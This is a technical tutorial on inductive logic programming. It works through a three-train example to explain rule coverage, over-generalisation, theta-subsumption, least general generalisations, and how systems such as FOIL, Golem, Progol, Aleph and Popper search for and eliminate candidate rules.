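# Learning readable rules from few examples with inductive logic programming, and detecting rules that over-generalise

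## What inductive logic programming learns, and what it means for a rule to go too far

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns general rules from particular cases and writes them in formal logic. The program takes labelled examples, along with facts and definitions about the subject, and returns a few if-then rules that a person can read and a computer can run. Researchers have used ILP to compare candidate drugs and to form hypotheses about yeast genes. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) contrasts ILP with neural networks, in that a neural network turns a table of features into a table of numerical weights, whereas an ILP system produces rules in the same language as its data.

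A rule learned from a few examples also applies to many cases that nobody has checked, and it may cover some that it shouldn't. This is a problem for anyone who uses the rule to make predictions. It is probably a worse problem for anyone who uses it as a readable summary of another system, such as a neural network, because a clear summary can still describe the system incorrectly.

### Three trains

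The field's standard toy problem, which the early machine-learning researcher Ryszard Michalski published in 1980, is to find a rule that separates five eastbound trains from five westbound ones. *V-LoL* (Helff, Stammer and colleagues, 2023) turned the trains into 3D images to test vision systems. *SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025) used trains again in a benchmark of 19,000 rule-finding tasks for language models.

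Three trains are enough here. Train t1 is eastbound and has one car, short and closed. Train t2 is eastbound and has two cars, one short and closed, the other long and open. Train t3 is not eastbound, and its one car is short and open. In the notation of Prolog, a logic programming language, the make-up of the trains looks like this:

```
has_car(t1,c1).  short(c1).  closed(c1).
has_car(t2,c2).  short(c2).  closed(c2).
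has_car(t2,c3).  long(c3).   open(c3).
has_car(t3,c4).  short(c4).  open(c4).
```

These facts are the background knowledge. The examples are the labels, with east(t1) and east(t2) positive and east(t3) negative. The background knowledge may also include general definitions, such as one stating that any car with a roof is a closed car.

The learner's output consists of clauses, which is the logician's word for rules of this form:

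```
east(X) :- has_car(X,Y), short(Y).
```

The part before ":-" is the head and the part after it is the body. The symbol ":-" means "if", a comma means "and", and capital letters are variables. X occurs in the head and stands for any train. Y occurs only in the body and stands for at least one car. So the clause means "X is eastbound if X has a short car".

The meaning of a rule depends on which variables repeat. The body has_car(X,Y), short(Y), closed(Y) requires a single car to be both short and closed. The body has_car(X,Y), short(Y), has_car(X,Z), closed(Z) also matches a train with a short open car and a long closed one. A table with one row per train cannot naturally express this difference, which is much of the reason for using logic.

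### Which trains a clause covers

A set of learned clauses H covers an example e if H and the background knowledge B together imply e, written B ∪ H ⊨ e. H must be complete, meaning it covers every positive example, and consistent, meaning it covers no negative one. *Neuro-symbolic Weak Supervision*, a 2025 paper, still states the same two conditions.

The table below applies them to six clauses. Its last column relies on a count of the possible trains. Suppose a train has one or two cars, each car is short or long and open or closed, and the order of the cars doesn't matter. There are then fourteen possible combinations of cars, four with one car and ten with two. Three of these combinations have labels and eleven don't.

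| East if the train has … | Labelled trains covered | Complete | Consistent | Unlabelled make-ups covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a car | t1, t2, t3 | yes | no | 11 |
| a short car | t1, t2, t3 | yes | no | 6 |
| a long car | t2 | no | yes | 8 |
| an open car | t2, t3 | no | no | 7 |
| a closed car | t1, t2 | yes | yes | 7 |
| a car both short and closed | t1, t2 | yes | yes | 3 |

Real labels contain mistakes, so there may be no sensible rule that is both complete and consistent. Most systems therefore settle for rules that cover many positives and few negatives. According to Cropper and Dumančić, Aleph, a widely used ILP system, by default scores a rule by the number of positives it covers minus the number of negatives it covers. By that score, "a short car" (two minus one) ties with "a long car" (one minus zero), although "a short car" covers the negative t3 and "a long car"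 misses the positive t1. The last two clauses in the table also tie, with a score of two each.

Some concepts need more than one clause. Under Theory X, one of the rules in *V-LoL*, a train is eastbound if it has a short closed car or if a car carrying a barrel is somewhere behind a car carrying a golden vase. Each alternative becomes a clause with the same head, and together the two clauses cover every train that either one covers. If Theory X were the true rule for the three trains, "a car both short and closed" would be too narrow, but we couldn't tell that from the three labels.

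### Two ways to cover too much

People call a rule over-general when it has either of two different faults, and it helps to have separate names for them.

A rule is contradicted if it covers a known negative example. Train t3 contradicts the rule "a train is eastbound if it has a short car", since t3 has a short car and is not eastbound. A computer can usually determine whether a labelled train contradicts a rule by running the rule on it.

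A rule's untested coverage is the set of unlabelled cases it covers. The clause about closed cars fits all three trains, but it also covers a train whose only car is long and closed. If such a train is not eastbound, the rule is wrong, and checking it against the existing examples would not reveal the error.

Whether a rule goes too far depends partly on a convention. Muggleton and De Raedt (1994), in *Inductive Logic Programming*, take two birds, Tweety and Oliver, of which only Tweety is known to fly. The clause flies(X) :- bird(X) implies that Oliver flies too, which they call an "inductive leap". Under the closed-world assumption, anything that cannot be derived from the data counts as false. "Oliver flies" then becomes a negative example and contradicts the clause, even though no one has learned anything new about Oliver. Muggleton and De Raedt report that most applications of the time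 listed only positive examples and derived the negatives in this way. So when a rule is said to cover no negatives, those negatives may have been assumed rather than observed.

Hypotheses that explain the same evidence can also differ in how much untested coverage they have. In another example from Muggleton and De Raedt, an expedition reports a creature with wings and a beak. Both "it is a bird" and "it is a vulture" explain the report, but they call the vulture hypothesis more speculative. Their background knowledge states that every vulture is a carnivore, so that hypothesis also implies that the creature eats meat, which nobody has observed. Similarly, in the trains example, the rules "a closed car" and "a car both short and closed" agree on every labelled train, but the first covers seven unlabelled make-ups and the second covers three.

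Aiming for zero untested coverage would be a mistake. The two facts east(t1) and east(t2), taken as a hypothesis, are complete and consistent and have no untested coverage, but they predict nothing because they only repeat the examples. Any useful rule covers unlabelled cases, and outside toy problems it covers far more of them than labelled ones. In the *V-LoL* images of Helff and colleagues, a car has one of five colours, two lengths, two wall types, five roof settings and two axle counts. That allows up to 200 kinds of car, ignoring loads, and up to 1.6 billion four-car trains. No training set will label more than a tiny fraction of them. We can still ask which unlabelled cases a rule covers, and what reason there is to expect its prediction to hold for them.

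### Why a few examples can be enough

Three examples can eliminate most of the candidate rules when the learner has few to choose from. Suppose a clause may mention one car and give it any combination of the properties short, long, open and closed. That allows sixteen possible bodies, counting the one with no properties. Train t1 eliminates every body that contains "long" or "open", which leaves four. Train t3 eliminates the two of those without "closed". The remaining bodies are "a closed car" and "a car both short and closed", and train t2 eliminates neither.

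Train t3 is so informative because it differs from t1 only in its roof. One setting of Helff and colleagues' task generator creates such pairs by copying a positive train and changing only the facts that the hidden rule depends on, so that the copy becomes a negative.

A learner's language bias is the set of restrictions on which clauses it may consider. The user often writes these restrictions as mode declarations, which list the predicates (named properties and relations) that may occur in the head or body of a clause, how often each may occur, and what types of argument it takes. A declaration can also prevent clauses from naming individual trains, so the learner cannot simply return east(t1) as its answer.

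ILP systems can learn from few examples partly because background knowledge supplies much of the information they need. According to Muggleton and De Raedt, the ILP systems Golem and FOIL could learn the sorting procedure quick-sort from as few as six or ten examples. But the background knowledge already contained working definitions of how to split a list around a value and how to join two lists, so the systems only had to combine them. Muggleton (1991), in *Inductive Logic Programming*, describes a model of water flowing between the two arms of a U-shaped tube, which Golem learned from 169 examples and 5,408 background facts, or 32 facts per example.

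But someone has to supply all this background knowledge, and supply it correctly. Cropper and Dumančić show how a system learns to return the last letter of a word from three examples, given relations for the head of a list, its tail and the empty list. Without the tail relation, most systems could not express the answer. Irrelevant relations also do harm, because they enlarge the space the learner must search. Experts usually write the background knowledge by hand, which is expensive, and the field is often criticised for it.

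A tight language bias can also make a rule look better supported than it is, which bears directly on over-generalising. Cropper and Dumančić give an example with four people, one of them happy, and six candidate rules. Under the only complete and consistent candidate, a person is happy if they build lego for a living and enjoy lego. The evidence for this rule is a single happy person, Alice. It is the only rule left at least as much because the list of candidates was short as because of the data.

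### What an auditor wants from a rule

An auditor who is given learned rules as a description of a trained system needs to be able to read them. Michalski already cared about readability in the 1970s, and Sammut's *The Origins of Inductive Logic Programming* reports his recipe of few alternatives, short conjunctions and, if possible, no recursion (no rule that refers to itself). Logical form alone doesn't guarantee readability. For example, Cropper and Dumančić print a correct program for a simple cipher that they themselves call long and difficult to read.

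It is easier to read a rule than to know which cases it covers. The rule "Eastbound if it has a closed car" is easy to understand, but it covers nine of the fourteen make-ups, and seven of those have no label.

The auditor also has to know how well the rule describes the system. The usual measure is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the rule and the system give the same output. In this comparison, "eastbound" means that the system classifies the train as eastbound, whichever way the train actually goes. A rule could therefore be correct about the trains but misdescribe the network that classifies them.

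An auditor who can run the system can query it for a missing label, unlike a scientist with a fixed set of observations. Sammut traces a suitable way of choosing queries to *A Study of Thinking*, a 1956 psychology book by Bruner, Goodnow and Austin. The auditor changes one attribute of a positive case and checks whether the label changes. If it does, the attribute belongs to the concept. Changing the roof of t1 gives t3, whose label is already known. Changing the length of t1 gives the train with one long closed car, whose label would decide between the two surviving clauses.

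Sammut's own program Marvin, from 1981, worked in roughly this way. It constructed an object that its current rule covered and asked a human trainer whether the object belonged to the concept. Sammut acknowledges that no number of examples makes it certain that the rule is correct. Marvin relied on the assumption that its memory already held every predicate the concept required, which an auditor of a neural network can rarely assume. Under that assumption, one well-chosen example was enough to expose a bad generalisation.

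### From Plotkin to Muggleton

When several rules fit the examples, a learner has to choose one, and the founders of the field made this choice differently. Automated theorem provers rely on unification, an operation that finds the most general common instance of two expressions. In 1970 Gordon Plotkin, then a doctoral student at Edinburgh, took up a colleague's suggestion that the reverse operation might be useful for induction. He developed the least general generalisation, the most specific clause that is at least as general as each of the clauses it comes from. John Reynolds independently found the same operation and published it the same year. In his 1971 thesis, *Automatic methods of inductive inference*, Plotkin proved that any two clauses have a least general generalisation when there is no background knowledge, and used a program to find definitions in noughts and crosses and in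 family relationships. With background knowledge, the generalisation can be infinitely long.

That obstacle led Ehud Shapiro to search from general to specific instead. Shapiro (1981), in *An Algorithm That Infers Theories from Facts*, modelled the procedure on Karl Popper's account of science as conjecture and refutation. His Model Inference System, written in Prolog, takes in one fact at a time. If the current theory implies something false, it is too general, and the system traces the faulty derivation back to a false clause and deletes it. If the theory fails to imply something true, it is too specific, and the system adds more specific versions of clauses it deleted earlier. A theory counts as too general only when a fact contradicts it, however many untested cases it covers. Shapiro proved that, for a broad family of problems, the procedure eventually settles on a correct theory, but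 nothing indicates when it has done so.

Stephen Muggleton named the field in the 1991 paper and placed it at the intersection of logic programming and machine learning. *Learning relations and logic programs* (Bergadano and Gunetti, 1994) records that the first workshop took place in Portugal that same year. Muggleton called the basic problem "under-constrained" because, in the worst case, infinitely many hypotheses fit the examples, and logic alone gives no reason to pick one. He listed three preferences for choosing among them. Plotkin preferred the least general hypothesis, Shapiro the most general, and Muggleton himself the one that compresses the observations most. Of the two clauses that fit the three trains, Plotkin's preference selects "a car both short and closed", which covers three untested make-ups, and Shapiro's selects "a closed car", which covers seven.

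## The theory of theta-subsumption: how rules are ordered from general to specific

Plotkin preferred the least general hypothesis that fits the examples and Shapiro the most general, so both needed a way to tell which of two clauses is more general. We can list the trains that each clause covers and compare the lists when there are only fourteen possible trains, but this is impractical with 1.6 billion, and in many problems the list is infinite. Theta-subsumption avoids the lists by comparing the clauses as written.

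### One check by hand

A clause is true if its head is true or at least one condition in its body is false. Logicians therefore treat a clause as a set of literals, where a literal is an atom such as short(Y) or the negation of one. The set contains the head as it stands and the negation of each body condition. Clause C theta-subsumes clause D if some substitution θ for the variables of C turns C into a subset of D, written Cθ ⊆ D. C is then at least as general as D. For rules, this means that θ turns the head of C into the head of D and every condition of C into some condition of D, though D may have extra conditions.

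```
C:  east(X) :- has_car(X,Y), short(Y), has_car(X,Z), closed(Z).
D:  east(X) :- has_car(X,Y), short(Y), closed(Y).
```

Only D requires a single car to be both short and closed. If we replace Z by Y in C, its two has_car conditions become identical and count once, since a set has no duplicates. This leaves D, so C theta-subsumes D. For D to theta-subsume C, a substitution would have to map D's Y to a variable that is both short and closed in C. No such variable exists, because C requires only Y to be short and only Z to be closed. C is therefore strictly more general than D.

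The table places these two clauses among the simpler ones and shows how many of the fourteen make-ups each covers. Every clause theta-subsumes all those below it, except that "a short car" and "a closed car" are incomparable.

| East if the train has … | Make-ups covered |
| --- | --- |
| a car | 14 |
| a short car | 9 |
| a closed car | 9 |
| a short car and a closed car, possibly the same one | 6 |
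| a car both short and closed | 5 |

Papers differ on which way to write the order sign, so it is safer to say in words which clause is more general. According to Nienhuys-Cheng and de Wolf, in *Least Generalizations and Greatest Specializations of Sets of Clauses*, Plotkin put the more general clause on the "less than" side and Reynolds put it on the "greater than" side. Nienhuys-Cheng and de Wolf follow Reynolds, but Cerna and Kutsia (2023), in *Anti-unification and Generalization*, use the same sign to mean "more specific than".

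### The least general generalisation of two trains

To generalise from t1 and t2, we first write each one as a clause whose body holds the facts about that train.

```
east(t1) :- has_car(t1,c1), short(c1), closed(c1).
east(t2) :- has_car(t2,c2), short(c2), closed(c2),
            has_car(t2,c3), long(c3), open(c3).
```

Plotkin's method pairs every literal of the first clause with every literal of the second that has the same predicate and sign. For each pair of literals, it keeps what they share and replaces each pair of differing names with a variable, always using the same variable for the same pair of names. Here X replaces the pair t1 and t2, Y replaces c1 and c2, and Z replaces c1 and c3.

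| From t1 | From t2 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| east(t1) | east(t2) | east(X) |
| has_car(t1,c1) | has_car(t2,c2) | has_car(X,Y) |
| has_car(t1,c1) | has_car(t2,c3) | has_car(X,Z) |
| short(c1) | short(c2) | short(Y) |
| closed(c1) | closed(c2) | closed(Y) |

The conditions long(c3) and open(c3) have no partner in the first clause, so they drop out. The raw result is

```
east(X) :- has_car(X,Y), has_car(X,Z), short(Y), closed(Y).
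```

The condition has_car(X,Z) is redundant because Z can be mapped to Y. Removing it leaves "a car both short and closed", the clause that Plotkin's preference selected.

The rule about reusing variables matters most because it preserves the information that one car is both short and closed. If each mismatch got a fresh variable, the result would contain short(Y) and closed(W), which could describe different cars. Cerna and Kutsia illustrate this with the terms f(a, g(a, b)) and f(c, g(c, d)), which generalise to f(x, g(x, y)). The repeated x records that two positions always match. The terms f(x, g(y, z)), f(x, y) and x alone also cover both originals, but they lose some of the pattern.

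The result is the least general one because any clause G that theta-subsumes both train clauses is at least as general as the lgg. Each literal of G maps to a literal of the first clause and to a literal of the second. The method has already generalised this pair of literals, so G can be mapped into the result by replacing each of its variables with the variable, or the shared name, for the corresponding pair of terms.

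Muggleton and De Raedt give an example with two father-child pairs. Tom is Ann's father, and the clause for this pair states that Tom is Ann's parent, Tom is male and Ann is female. Jef is Paul's father, and the clause for that pair states that Jef is Paul's parent and both are male. The least general generalisation (lgg) of the two clauses is father(X,Y) :- parent(X,Y), male(X), male(Z). The literal male(Z) comes from pairing Tom with Paul. It is redundant because replacing Z with X turns it into male(X), which the clause already contains. Removing it leaves the ordinary definition of a father, learned from two positive examples and no negative ones.

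Raw lggs can become very large. Two clauses with m and n literals can form up to m × n pairs. The trains have four and seven literals, so the limit is 28, though only five pairs match. Each further example multiplies this limit, so the limit grows exponentially with the number of examples. Reduction can shrink the result, but only after the program has built it and found which literals are redundant.

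### What the ordering guarantees

Theta-subsumption is reflexive, because every clause subsumes itself. It is also transitive. If C subsumes D and D subsumes E, then C subsumes E, because we can apply one substitution after the other. Two different clauses are equivalent if they subsume each other, as the raw and reduced lgg do. Plotkin showed that each group of equivalent clauses has a shortest member that is unique except for the names of its variables.

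Up to this equivalence, the clauses form a lattice, so any two of them have a least general generalisation and a greatest specialisation. Nienhuys-Cheng and de Wolf construct the greatest specialisation by giving the two clauses separate variables, making their heads identical and combining their conditions. For "a short car" and "a closed car", this gives "a short car and a closed car, possibly the same one", which covers six make-ups. The clause "a car both short and closed" also specialises both, but it is one step more specific.

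A program can always decide whether C theta-subsumes D, because each variable of C must map to one of the terms in D, which leaves only finitely many substitutions to try. However, the problem is NP-complete, and no known method is fast on every pair of clauses.

If C theta-subsumes D, then C also logically implies D, since a substitution only picks out a special case and extra conditions only weaken a rule. The converse fails for some recursive clauses. Muggleton (1995), in *Inverse Entailment and Progol*, gives this version of the standard counterexample, where s(X) is the number after X:

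```
C:  nat(s(X)) :- nat(X).
D:  nat(s(s(Y))) :- nat(Y).
```

C means that the number after a natural number is also natural. If we apply C twice, we get D, so C implies D. But C doesn't theta-subsume D, because the heads match only if we replace X with s(Y). The condition of C then becomes nat(s(Y)), which D doesn't contain.

Implication and theta-subsumption differ only in cases of this kind. Muggleton reports that if C implies D without subsuming it, then either D is true whatever the facts are, or proving D requires applying C to its own output. A clause about eastbound trains that has no "east" in its body can't be applied to its own output. So for rules that do not refer to themselves, theta-subsumption agrees with implication when no background knowledge is involved.

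For recursive rules, even the least general generalisation (lgg) can over-generalise. An example from Nienhuys-Cheng and de Wolf is easier to follow when restated with people at a round table, where around(X,Y,Z) means that X, Y and Z sit in that order.

```
around(X,Y,Z) :- around(Y,Z,X).
around(X,Y,Z) :- around(Z,X,Y).
```

The first clause rotates the three people one way and the second rotates them the other way. Two rotations one way equal one rotation the other way, so the clauses are logically equivalent, and either would serve as a least generalisation of both. Their lgg under theta-subsumption is around(X,Y,Z) :- around(U,V,W), which means that if any three people sit in some order, then every three people sit in every order. An lgg is least general only under the chosen ordering, and theta-subsumption does not capture the equivalence of these two clauses.

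Ordering clauses by implication instead is difficult because implication is undecidable, even between Horn clauses, which have at most one head. Marcinkowski and Pacholski proved in 1992 that no program can give the right answer for every pair of Horn clauses. Niblett had claimed the opposite in 1988, and *Constructing Refinement Operators by Decomposing Logical Implication* (Nienhuys-Cheng, van der Laag and van der Torre, 1995) still repeated Niblett's claim. Two Horn clauses may also have no least generalisation under implication that is itself a Horn clause. For example, nat(s(X)) :- nat(X) and nat(s(s(Y))) :- nat(X) each imply both nat(s(s(X))) :- nat(X) and nat(s(s(s(X)))) :- nat(X). No more specific Horn clause implies both, and the two generalisations aren't equivalent, so no Horn clause is the least.

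Nienhuys-Cheng and de Wolf proved that any finite set of clauses without function symbols such as s has a least generalisation under implication, if the result may have several alternative heads. An algorithm can compute it, but they acknowledge that the algorithm is very inefficient. It runs through 2^(2^(2l)) sets of clauses, where l is the number of atoms that the available predicates, constants and variables can form. For three atoms, that is 2^64 sets.

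### Bringing in background knowledge

Plain theta-subsumption does not account for what the predicates mean. Suppose the background knowledge includes the rule that any car with a roof is closed. "A closed car" is then a more general condition than "a car with a roof", but neither clause theta-subsumes the other, because one contains closed(Y) and the other contains roof(Y).

Plotkin's relative subsumption deals with this by allowing some deduction first. We can derive the clause about roofed cars from the clause about closed cars and the background rule, and then apply the ordinary test to that derived clause. As Muggleton and De Raedt define it, the derivation may use each clause at most once. The nat example still fails because it needs the same clause twice.

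Buntine's generalised subsumption is a special case for definite clauses, which have exactly one head. To compare the two train clauses, we take an arbitrary train d with a roofed car e and add has_car(d,e) and roof(e) to the background knowledge. The closed-car clause is more general if its body can now be proved for d. The proof succeeds because the background rule derives closed(e) from roof(e).

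When the background knowledge is a finite list of facts, a relative lgg always exists. To find it, we add all the facts to the body of each example and take the ordinary lgg. For the trains, we add all twelve facts to both east(t1) and east(t2), and the result has 34 conditions. Twelve are the original facts, which are true anyway, and eighteen concern other trains and cars. Only four mention X or one of its cars, and these are the four we found earlier. Muggleton puts the worst case at (n + 1)^m literals for n facts and m examples, which is 169 here. Ten examples with these twelve facts would produce about 1.1 million conditions before any reduction.

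If the background knowledge contains general rules, the relative lgg may not exist. This can happen when the rules have infinitely many consequences. In Muggleton's list example, the background clause member(X,[X|Y]) means that any item belongs to every list that starts with it. That clause entails member(3,[3]), member(3,[3,3]), member(3,[3,3,3]) and so on, and the most specific clause would have to include them all.

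Nienhuys-Cheng and de Wolf showed that, under implication relative to background knowledge, a least generalisation can fail to exist even without function symbols. In their example, the observations are P(a) and P(b), and the background knowledge states that if anything has property Q, then a and b both have property P. For any constant d, the hypothesis "everything has P, or d has Q" then implies both observations, whichever half is true. A least generalisation would have to follow from this hypothesis for every d. But a clause mentions only finitely many constants, and it does not follow from the hypothesis when d is a constant it does not mention.

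Even simple equations can give two terms more than one least general generalisation. If the order and grouping of the arguments of f don't matter, then f(f(a,a),b) and f(f(b,b),a) have two, f(f(x,x),y) and f(f(x,a),b). In the survey by Cerna and Kutsia, some equational theories give finitely many least general generalisations, some infinitely many and some none. A learner with rich background knowledge is therefore not guaranteed a single least general rule.

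### Downwards: refinement operators and FOIL

A learner can use this ordering to narrow its search. If a clause does not cover a positive example, neither does any more specific clause, so a search that starts from a general clause can skip all of them.

Shapiro's system moved downwards by means of a refinement operator. The operator takes a clause and returns slightly more specific ones, either by adding a condition or by applying a substitution. The substitution may merge two variables, put a constant in place of a variable, or put in a function applied to new variables. The clause about closed cars is four steps below the clause that calls everything eastbound:

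```
east(X).
east(X) :- has_car(V,Y).              (new condition)
east(X) :- has_car(X,Y).              (merge V with X)
east(X) :- has_car(X,Y), closed(W).   (new condition)
east(X) :- has_car(X,Y), closed(Y).   (merge W with Y)
```

Ideally, a refinement operator should be finite, so that each clause has finitely many refinements. It should also be complete, so that repeated steps reach every more specific clause, at least up to equivalence, and proper, so that every step leads to a strictly more specific clause. Shapiro claimed that his operator was complete, in the sense of reaching every reduced clause from the empty one, but van der Laag (1992) showed that it misses some.

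No refinement operator can have all three properties for unrestricted clauses. *Completeness and Properness of Refinement Operators in Inductive Logic Programming* (1998) traces this to clauses that have infinitely many nearest neighbours in the ordering, or that lack a nearest neighbour where the operator would need one.

An example with rings shows how this can happen. Let link be any relation between two things, and let clause C have the conditions link(Y,Z) and link(Z,Y), which form a ring of two links. Adding a separate ring of three, nine or 27 links to C gives a clause that is strictly more specific than C, because a ring with an odd number of links cannot wrap around a ring of two. But a ring of nine can wrap three times around a ring of three, so the clause with nine is more general than the clause with three. The clause with 27 is more general again, and tripling the ring repeatedly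 gives an endless series of clauses, each more general than the last but still more specific than C.

A finite operator applied to C returns only finitely many clauses. To reach the whole series, at least one of these clauses would have to be more general than infinitely many members of the series, and hence than all of them. That clause has a fixed length, so none of its parts can go all the way around the largest rings. Parts that don't go all the way around also fit onto the ring of two, so the clause is equivalent to C and the step was not proper.

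Nienhuys-Cheng and colleagues describe two solutions. The learner can accept some steps that lead to equivalent clauses, or it can search only a finite set of clauses. Practical systems already limit the length of clauses and the depth of variables, so when a learner finds no better rule, one may still exist outside those limits.

FOIL also searches downwards, but greedily. It starts with a bare head and adds one condition at a time until the clause covers no negative examples. It then sets aside the positives that the clause covers and repeats the process with a new clause until no positives remain. Quinlan and Cameron-Jones describe FOIL in detail in *Induction of Logic Programs*.

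FOIL chooses conditions by information gain, calculated from bindings, which are ways of filling in a clause's variables. If a partial clause has n⁺ bindings from positive examples and n⁻ from negative ones, learning that a binding is positive gives I = −log₂(n⁺ / (n⁺ + n⁻)) bits of information. The gain from a new condition is k × (I before − I after), where k is the number of existing positive bindings that can satisfy it. For the trains, has_car(X,Y) is added first, with a gain of 0.34 bits. It leaves three positive bindings (c1, c2 and c3) and one negative (c4). The four properties of cars then score as follows.

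| Condition added | Positive bindings | Negative bindings | Gain in bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| closed(Y) | 2 | 0 | 0.83 |
| long(Y) | 1 | 0 | 0.42 |
| short(Y) | 2 | 1 | −0.34 |
| open(Y) | 1 | 1 | −0.58 |

The literal closed(Y) scores best on this measure. Adding it means the clause no longer covers t3, which leaves no negatives to exclude, so FOIL would stop at "a closed car" without adding short(Y).

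FOIL itself would not return this clause from three examples, because it requires that encoding a clause take no more bits than identifying the examples it covers. Identifying two examples out of three takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, while naming just one of the five relations takes about 2.3. This limit rules out complicated clauses that cover few examples, but it doesn't make a clause any more specific.

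### Upwards: Golem

Golem, which Muggleton and Feng developed around 1990, works upwards from the examples. It builds relative lggs from small sets of positive examples and uses negative examples to keep the lggs from becoming too general. To avoid infinite lggs, it replaces the background rules with the facts that follow from them in at most h steps, where the user chooses h.

Golem also has to keep the lggs short, so it requires clauses to be determinate, which means that once we fix the variables in the head, every other variable in the clause has at most one possible value. Two numbers, i and j, limit how many steps a variable may be from the head and how many variables a condition may contain. Muggleton, Santos and Tamaddoni-Nezhad write in *Towards a system based on asymmetric relative minimal generalisation* that the length of Plotkin's relative lgg is exponential in the number of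 examples, and that Golem's restriction makes it polynomial.

The restriction to determinate clauses rules out the clauses we have been discussing, because train t2 has two cars and has_car(t2,Y) therefore has two answers. Muggleton reports that the restriction was also inappropriate for designing finite-element meshes. Golem was nevertheless the first ILP system with a wide variety of real applications, including fault diagnosis for satellites and the prediction of protein structure.

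An lgg is as specific as the ordering allows, but Golem generalises it further. According to Quinlan and Cameron-Jones, bottom-up systems of this type then drop conditions for as long as the clause covers no negatives. If we did this to "a car both short and closed", we could drop short(Y), because t3's only car is open, but we could not drop closed(Y). The result would be "a closed car", the same clause that a greedy top-down search finds.

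### Between two clauses: Progol and Aleph

Before searching from general clauses to specific ones, Progol sets a limit on how specific they can get. It takes one positive example and builds the bottom clause, the most specific clause in the permitted language that covers the example. If the background knowledge B and a hypothesis H together imply the example e, then B and "not e" together imply "not H". Progol therefore collects the literals that follow from B and "not e", and negates them to get the bottom clause.

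For train t2, the construction starts from the head east(t2). The mode declarations let Progol ask which cars the train has, which gives c2 and c3, and then which properties each car has. When variables replace the names, the bottom clause is

```
east(A) :- has_car(A,B), has_car(A,C), short(B), closed(B),
           long(C), open(C).
```

If we start from t1 instead, the bottom clause is east(A) :- has_car(A,B), short(B), closed(B). Leaving aside clauses that mention a second car, only five candidates lie between it and the bare head. The search never generates clauses about long or open cars, because t1 has none. Muggleton notes that the bottom clause usually has fewer than a hundred atoms when there are fewer than ten mode declarations. Bottom clauses are also related to Plotkin's construction, since the lgg of two bottom clauses is equivalent to the relative lgg of the two examples.

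Within these bounds, Progol looks for the clause that compresses the examples most, measuring size by the number of atoms. Muggleton proved that the search returns the best clause it can reach, or reports that no clause compresses the data. Some clauses are out of reach because the operator goes through the bottom clause in a fixed order and never goes back. For instance, the search cannot reach the usual recursive definition of multiplication from the example that one times one is one.

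On the trains, Progol would report no compression, because the rule "a closed car" has three atoms and replaces only two examples of one atom each. With more examples of the same kinds, it would rank "a closed car" above "a short, closed car", because the first rule covers the same examples with one fewer atom.

Aleph, which grew out of Progol, follows the same plan, and its basic loop has four steps:

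1. Pick a positive example that no learned clause covers yet. If there is none, stop.
2. Build the bottom clause for that example.
3. Search the clauses that are more general than the bottom clause, and keep the one with the best score.
4. Add that clause to the theory, remove the positives it covers, and return to step 1.

Suppose Aleph picks t1 first. "A closed car" and "a car both short and closed" tie for the best default score. By default, Aleph examines shorter clauses first and replaces the current best only with a clause that scores higher, so it keeps "a closed car". That clause covers t1 and t2, which leaves no positives, so the loop ends after one round. The more specific clause covers fewer untested cases, but the score doesn't measure this.

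## What the ordering can prove about a rule that covers too much

Aleph chose "a closed car" only because it examines shorter clauses first. Ordering clauses by generality supports firmer conclusions than this tie-break does, but it requires a negative example. If a negative example contradicts a clause, it also contradicts every more general clause.

If C theta-subsumes D, then C implies D, so whatever follows from D and the background knowledge also follows from C and the background knowledge. C therefore covers every negative example that D covers. This still holds when D is one clause of a longer program, provided that no rule has a condition that succeeds when another rule fails. Prolog allows such conditions, and with them an extra clause can remove conclusions as well as add them.

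This works only if "more general" means more than covering a larger number of examples. Cropper and Dumančić, in a footnote, call one hypothesis more general than another if it entails at least as many examples. By that definition, "a closed car" (which covers t1 and t2) is at least as general as "an open car" (t2 and t3), yet t3 is a counterexample only to "an open car".

### Six rules and one negative

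Any clause that covers both eastbound trains is at least as general as their lgg, "a car both short and closed". Six such clauses remain, up to equivalence, if every condition must also concern a car of X. This requirement excludes clauses such as "X is eastbound if some train somewhere has a short car".

| East if the train has … | Make-ups covered | Covers the negative t3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (no condition) | 14 | yes |
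| a car | 14 | yes |
| a short car | 9 | yes |
| a closed car | 9 | no |
| a short car and a closed car, possibly the same one | 6 | no |
| a car both short and closed | 5 | no |

We only have to test "a short car" against t3. Once it fails, "a car" and the rule with no condition fail too, because they are more general. This test doesn't rule out "a closed car", because it is not more general than "a short car".

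There are only six rules because the lgg describes one car with two properties. With three properties there would be 20 rules, with four 168, with five 7,581 and with six 7,828,354. With that many rules, being able to discard many of them after one test matters a great deal.

*Learning programs by learning from failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2020) introduces Popper, an ILP system built around this kind of elimination and named after the philosopher whose account of refutation had already guided Shapiro. In the paper's worked example, Popper has eight candidate programs for finding the last element of a list. It first tries "the first element", which covers no positive example, so it discards that program and two that are more specific. It then tries "the second element", which covers a negative example (the letter m for the word "emma"), so it discards that program and two that are more general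 and contain the same clause. These two tests remove six of the eight programs, and the next candidate, "reverse the list and take the first element", passes.

The elimination is only as reliable as the labels. If the true rule were "a short car" and someone had recorded t3's direction wrongly, that one mistake would remove the true rule and both rules above it. The 2020 version of Popper could not handle such errors, according to Cropper and Morel, whereas Aleph could.

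Plain theta-subsumption can also miss that an example contradicting one rule contradicts a more general one. If the background knowledge says that roofed cars are closed, a westbound train that contradicts "a car with a roof" also contradicts "a closed car". To infer this from the ordering, we need a relation that takes the background rule into account, such as Buntine's generalised subsumption.

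### Two more labels settle the rest

Three rules remain after t3, and they agree on ten of the fourteen make-ups. All three cover the five make-ups that include a short closed car, and none covers the five that have no closed car. If the true rule is one of the original six, three labels are enough to determine the direction of trains with those ten make-ups.

This lets us divide a rule's untested coverage. "A closed car" covers seven unlabelled make-ups. The other two survivors also cover three of these, so those three need no further checking. "A closed car" may over-generalise on the remaining four. Three of them have a closed car but no short car, and the fourth has a short open car and a long closed one.

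Two more trains are enough to choose between the remaining candidates. Train t4 has a short open car and a long closed car. Train t5 has only one car, which is long and closed.

| Is t4 eastbound? | Is t5 eastbound? | Rule that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | a closed car |
| yes | no | a short car and a closed car, possibly the same one |
| no | no | a car both short and closed |
| no | yes | none of the six |

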